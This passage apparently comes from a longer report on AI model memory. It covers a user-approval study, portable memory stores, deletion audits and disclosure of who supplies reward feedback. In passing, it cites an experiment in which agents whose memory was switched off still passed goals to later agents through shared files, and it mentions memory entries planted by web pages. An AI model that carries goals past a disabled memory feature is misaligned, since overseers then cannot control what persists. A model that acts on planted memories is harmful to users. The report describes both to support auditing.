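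The matching figures also leave out requirements that the system failed to save, because participants rated only stored entries. MemoSync's users had approved many of their entries themselves, which may have inclined them to rate those entries well. When the measure included whether each memory applied to the right session or project, MemoSync's lead over automatic memory was small enough to be due to chance.

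### The burden of approval

MemoSync's users inspected, approved or changed memory about 96 times on average. The whole study, including questionnaires, took a median of 131 minutes, so they did this more than once every minute and a half. Even so, they didn't report a heavier workload than the other groups, and a statistical test suggested that any difference was at most medium-sized. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people found the checks easy because the system presented each one at the right moment.

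But people who are paid for a two-hour study may tolerate interruptions that would annoy them at work. In a separate trial, nine developers used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. They valued having a say but wanted fewer confirmations. Two wanted simple instructions to skip confirmation, and another wanted the system to save a clearly stated naming preference without asking again. Zhang and colleagues note that language models tend to give all instructions similar priority, which may be why the system asked about trivial matters as well as important ones.

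The case for accepting some of this work is that users can govern an assistant's behaviour through its memory. The runner can't change the formula that ranks her memories, but she can edit a sentence in one and see the effect in her next conversation. An entry such as "ask before assuming that I'm in training" works as a standing rule. In MemoSync, a developer can make a rule compulsory for the next task and check whether the agent followed it.

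The objection is that this leaves oversight to users. Before building MemoSync, the researchers interviewed 12 developers who regularly used coding agents. None maintained the agent's memory continuously, and ten usually looked at it only when something had gone wrong. One opened his agent's memory during the interview and found more than a thousand lines. If people who write software don't keep up with an agent's memory, most users of a general assistant won't either.

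Asking users to approve memories can also shift blame onto them. If the runner clicks "accept" on a list of twelve entries that includes "limited mobility", the developer can later point out that she agreed to it, even though the system chose the wording, the order and what to leave off the list. Zhang and colleagues argue that a system should show which memories it didn't select and why, and should distinguish its own decisions from the user's, so that responsibility matches the influence each actually had.

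The objection justifies limiting what a developer asks of users, but it doesn't defeat the case for giving them control. The runner is the best judge of whether she has limited mobility, so the system should ask her about that entry. It could save her preference for short answers without asking, because she would soon notice a mistake and could easily fix it. She has no good way to detect a failed deletion or an entry planted by a web page, so the developer should remain responsible for both.

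### Memory that moves with the user

A user who dislikes an assistant's rules can also leave, but she may lose years of memory. European law gives her a right to take the data she supplied, but this mostly excludes what the system inferred. Several proposals would go further and store the memory outside any single assistant.

Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a workshop report, describes a design called the Human Context Protocol. The user's memory is kept in a store that she controls, and assistants must request information from it. One component checks whether the assistant has permission, another selects the minimum information the task needs, and a log records each access. In the report's example, a pupil called Alice switches to a new maths platform and shares only her maths results and learning preferences with it.

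Each entry has a source, a date and a level of confidence, and the store separates facts that users declared from a model's inferences. For example, it would store "I'm training for a marathon", which the user said, separately from "prefers high-carbohydrate dinners", which the system inferred.

This design moves part of retrieval out of the assistant, because the component that selects information decides what the assistant can read. The user sets the permissions, but whoever runs that component still has considerable power. Stanford HAI warns that if a few large AI companies control such a component, switching assistants will become harder. It also notes that the companies best placed to build one benefit from keeping memory where it is.

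Earlier personal data stores had trouble attracting users because people had to host them or keep adding data by hand, and few services could use them. Stanford HAI argues that language models remove some of these obstacles, since people can now state and update their preferences in ordinary sentences. That seems plausible, but it gives companies no reason to accept a rival's records.

*Memory as Asset* (Pan, Huang and Yang, 2026) proposes letting people trade memories as well as move them. Each memory would become an object with five parts: its content, its context, an owner, a set of permissions and a version number. Owners could share, license or sell these objects over a network. The paper is an early draft without a working system, and it is unclear about ownership, its central idea. It promises ownership to individuals, but its description of storage defines the owner as the agent that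 generated or acquired the memory.

Single ownership also works badly for memories about other people. A manager would own the note that Priya is unreliable with deadlines and could license it to Priya's next employer. If the new employer's assistant merged the note into its own memory, the manager couldn't withdraw it without the new employer's help.

Some assistants now offer a simpler option, an import tool that copies memories from a rival. This doesn't require a common standard, because the user can ask her old assistant to write out what it remembers and give the text to the new one. But the copy may be far from complete, because Jarin and colleagues found in their audit that a general question misses much of what an assistant has stored. Copying the old assistant's memory page may work better.

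| Material | Does it move? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Facts she stated | Usually, as text | An old fact arrives with a new date |
| Summaries and guesses | Often, mixed in with the facts | The new assistant treats a guess as something she said |
| Corrections | Only if the export includes them | The new assistant repeats the old mistake |
| Rules for saving, rewriting and retrieving | No | The same entries lead to different answers |
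| Whatever training on her chats changed in the weights | No | It stays in the old company's model |

Corrections are the hardest of these to move. If the runner replaced the marathon entry with "no longer runs", the export contains her correction. If she deleted the entry and also imports her old chats, the new assistant may read about the marathon there and save it again. To prevent this, the export would need a line such as "don't conclude that she is training for a marathon", which preserves the information she wanted to remove.

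The rules don't transfer because they are part of the product. Her new assistant might ignore an entry that her old one mentioned every day, or the reverse. Portability therefore lets her choose between companies' rules without giving her a say in writing them. It still helps her, since a company has more reason to fix a bad rule if its users can leave easily.

But every copy is another place where an error can survive. If someone uses four assistants and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of applying a correction, the chance that all four apply it is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Stanford HAI recognises that mistakes could spread between systems, and its report accidentally includes an example. A sample vaccination record dates a child's last flu dose to 12 October 2026, although the record was last updated on 2 February that year. The record is marked "confirmed", so a clinic that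 imported it might well trust the date.

More copies also mean more companies that can suffer a breach or receive a court order. A store that assistants consult as needed avoids some of this risk, but only if they don't save what they read. Withdrawing an assistant's permission blocks later requests but doesn't erase the answers it already received.

For most people, the best compromise is probably to move a short list of facts they have checked, each with its original date and source. A list of favourite foods and writing preferences makes it easier to switch to another company's assistant and does little harm if it leaks. The runner has less to gain from copying her medical history to an assistant she wants only for recipes.

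### Auditing memory

An independent auditor can run tests that a single user can't. To check whether deletion works, for example, the auditor could create two identical accounts, tell the assistant a secret in one of them, delete it, and then question the assistant in both. If the assistant reveals the secret more often in the account that once contained it, some of the deleted information has survived. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark that uses this comparison. They point out that the auditor should also report how often the assistant reveals the secret in each account, because the comparison would show no difference if both accounts leaked it equally often.

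The number of questions an auditor asks also matters. If the auditor asks 300 independent questions and never recovers the secret, the system could still reveal it in response to up to about 1 per cent of such questions, at a 95 per cent confidence level. That rate might be acceptable for a favourite food but not for the address of someone hiding from a violent partner.

Outside tests can't show whether a provenance record is complete or whether an old copy remains in a backup, so the auditor needs access to the system's internal records. Those records contain private information, so users also have to trust any auditor who can read them. A developer can reduce the privacy risk by letting the auditor work mainly with test accounts.

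The developer could also pass an audit by defining the system narrowly. Lin and colleagues' guarantees apply only within a declared boundary, so a deletion test that excludes backups can't detect a copy stored in a backup. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which some agents whose memory feature was switched off still passed their goals to later agents through shared files. The auditor should therefore help decide what the audit covers.

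### Disclosing who supplies correction

Memory audits don't reveal whose feedback shaped the model's weights. For anyone to audit that, a developer would have to disclose much more than the number of people who rated answers.

| Disclosure | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Numbers of paid raters, experts, users and AI graders, with languages, countries and relevant expertise | To find groups with few corrections or none |
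| The weight of each source in the final reward | To measure influence as well as participation |
| Instructions and written principles | To separate a rater's own judgement from the developer's |
| How the developer produced the answers that people compared | To find views that nobody had a chance to choose |
| Rules for excluding feedback and settling disagreements | To see whose objections the developer removed |
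| The memories the model could see when a user rated its answer | To separate bad memories from bad answers |

The weights are essential because counts alone can mislead. Suppose a model learns from 10,000 comparisons by doctors and 990,000 by ordinary users. The doctors supply 1 per cent of the comparisons, but they have far more influence than that if the developer builds a separate reward model from their choices and gives it half of the total score. A developer could also advertise a large and varied panel of raters whose choices hardly affect the result.

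Developers have some fair objections to full disclosure. Details about a small group of raters could identify its members, and knowing exactly how much each rating counts would help anyone planning a campaign of false ratings. Companies may also regard the balance of their reward signals as a trade secret. These objections justify publishing only totals and broad ranges and giving the exact figures to an auditor in confidence, but they don't justify publishing nothing. The experiments with public input into model principles showed that a company can explain how it selected participants and what it did with their views.

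An auditor with access to the data could also measure a group's influence directly by removing its comparisons, fitting the reward model again and checking which answers change rank. In the earlier example of a bereaved user, removing the religious raters' comparisons would show how much they had affected the choice between a religious reply and a secular one. Fitting a reward model takes much less computation than training a complete assistant, so the auditor could repeat the test for several groups.

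The test can't detect a group that supplied no comparisons. The auditor has to find such a gap by comparing the list of correctors with the people who use the assistant and the people, like Priya, whom its answers affect. The developer would then have to recruit people from the missing groups and ask them for comparisons.
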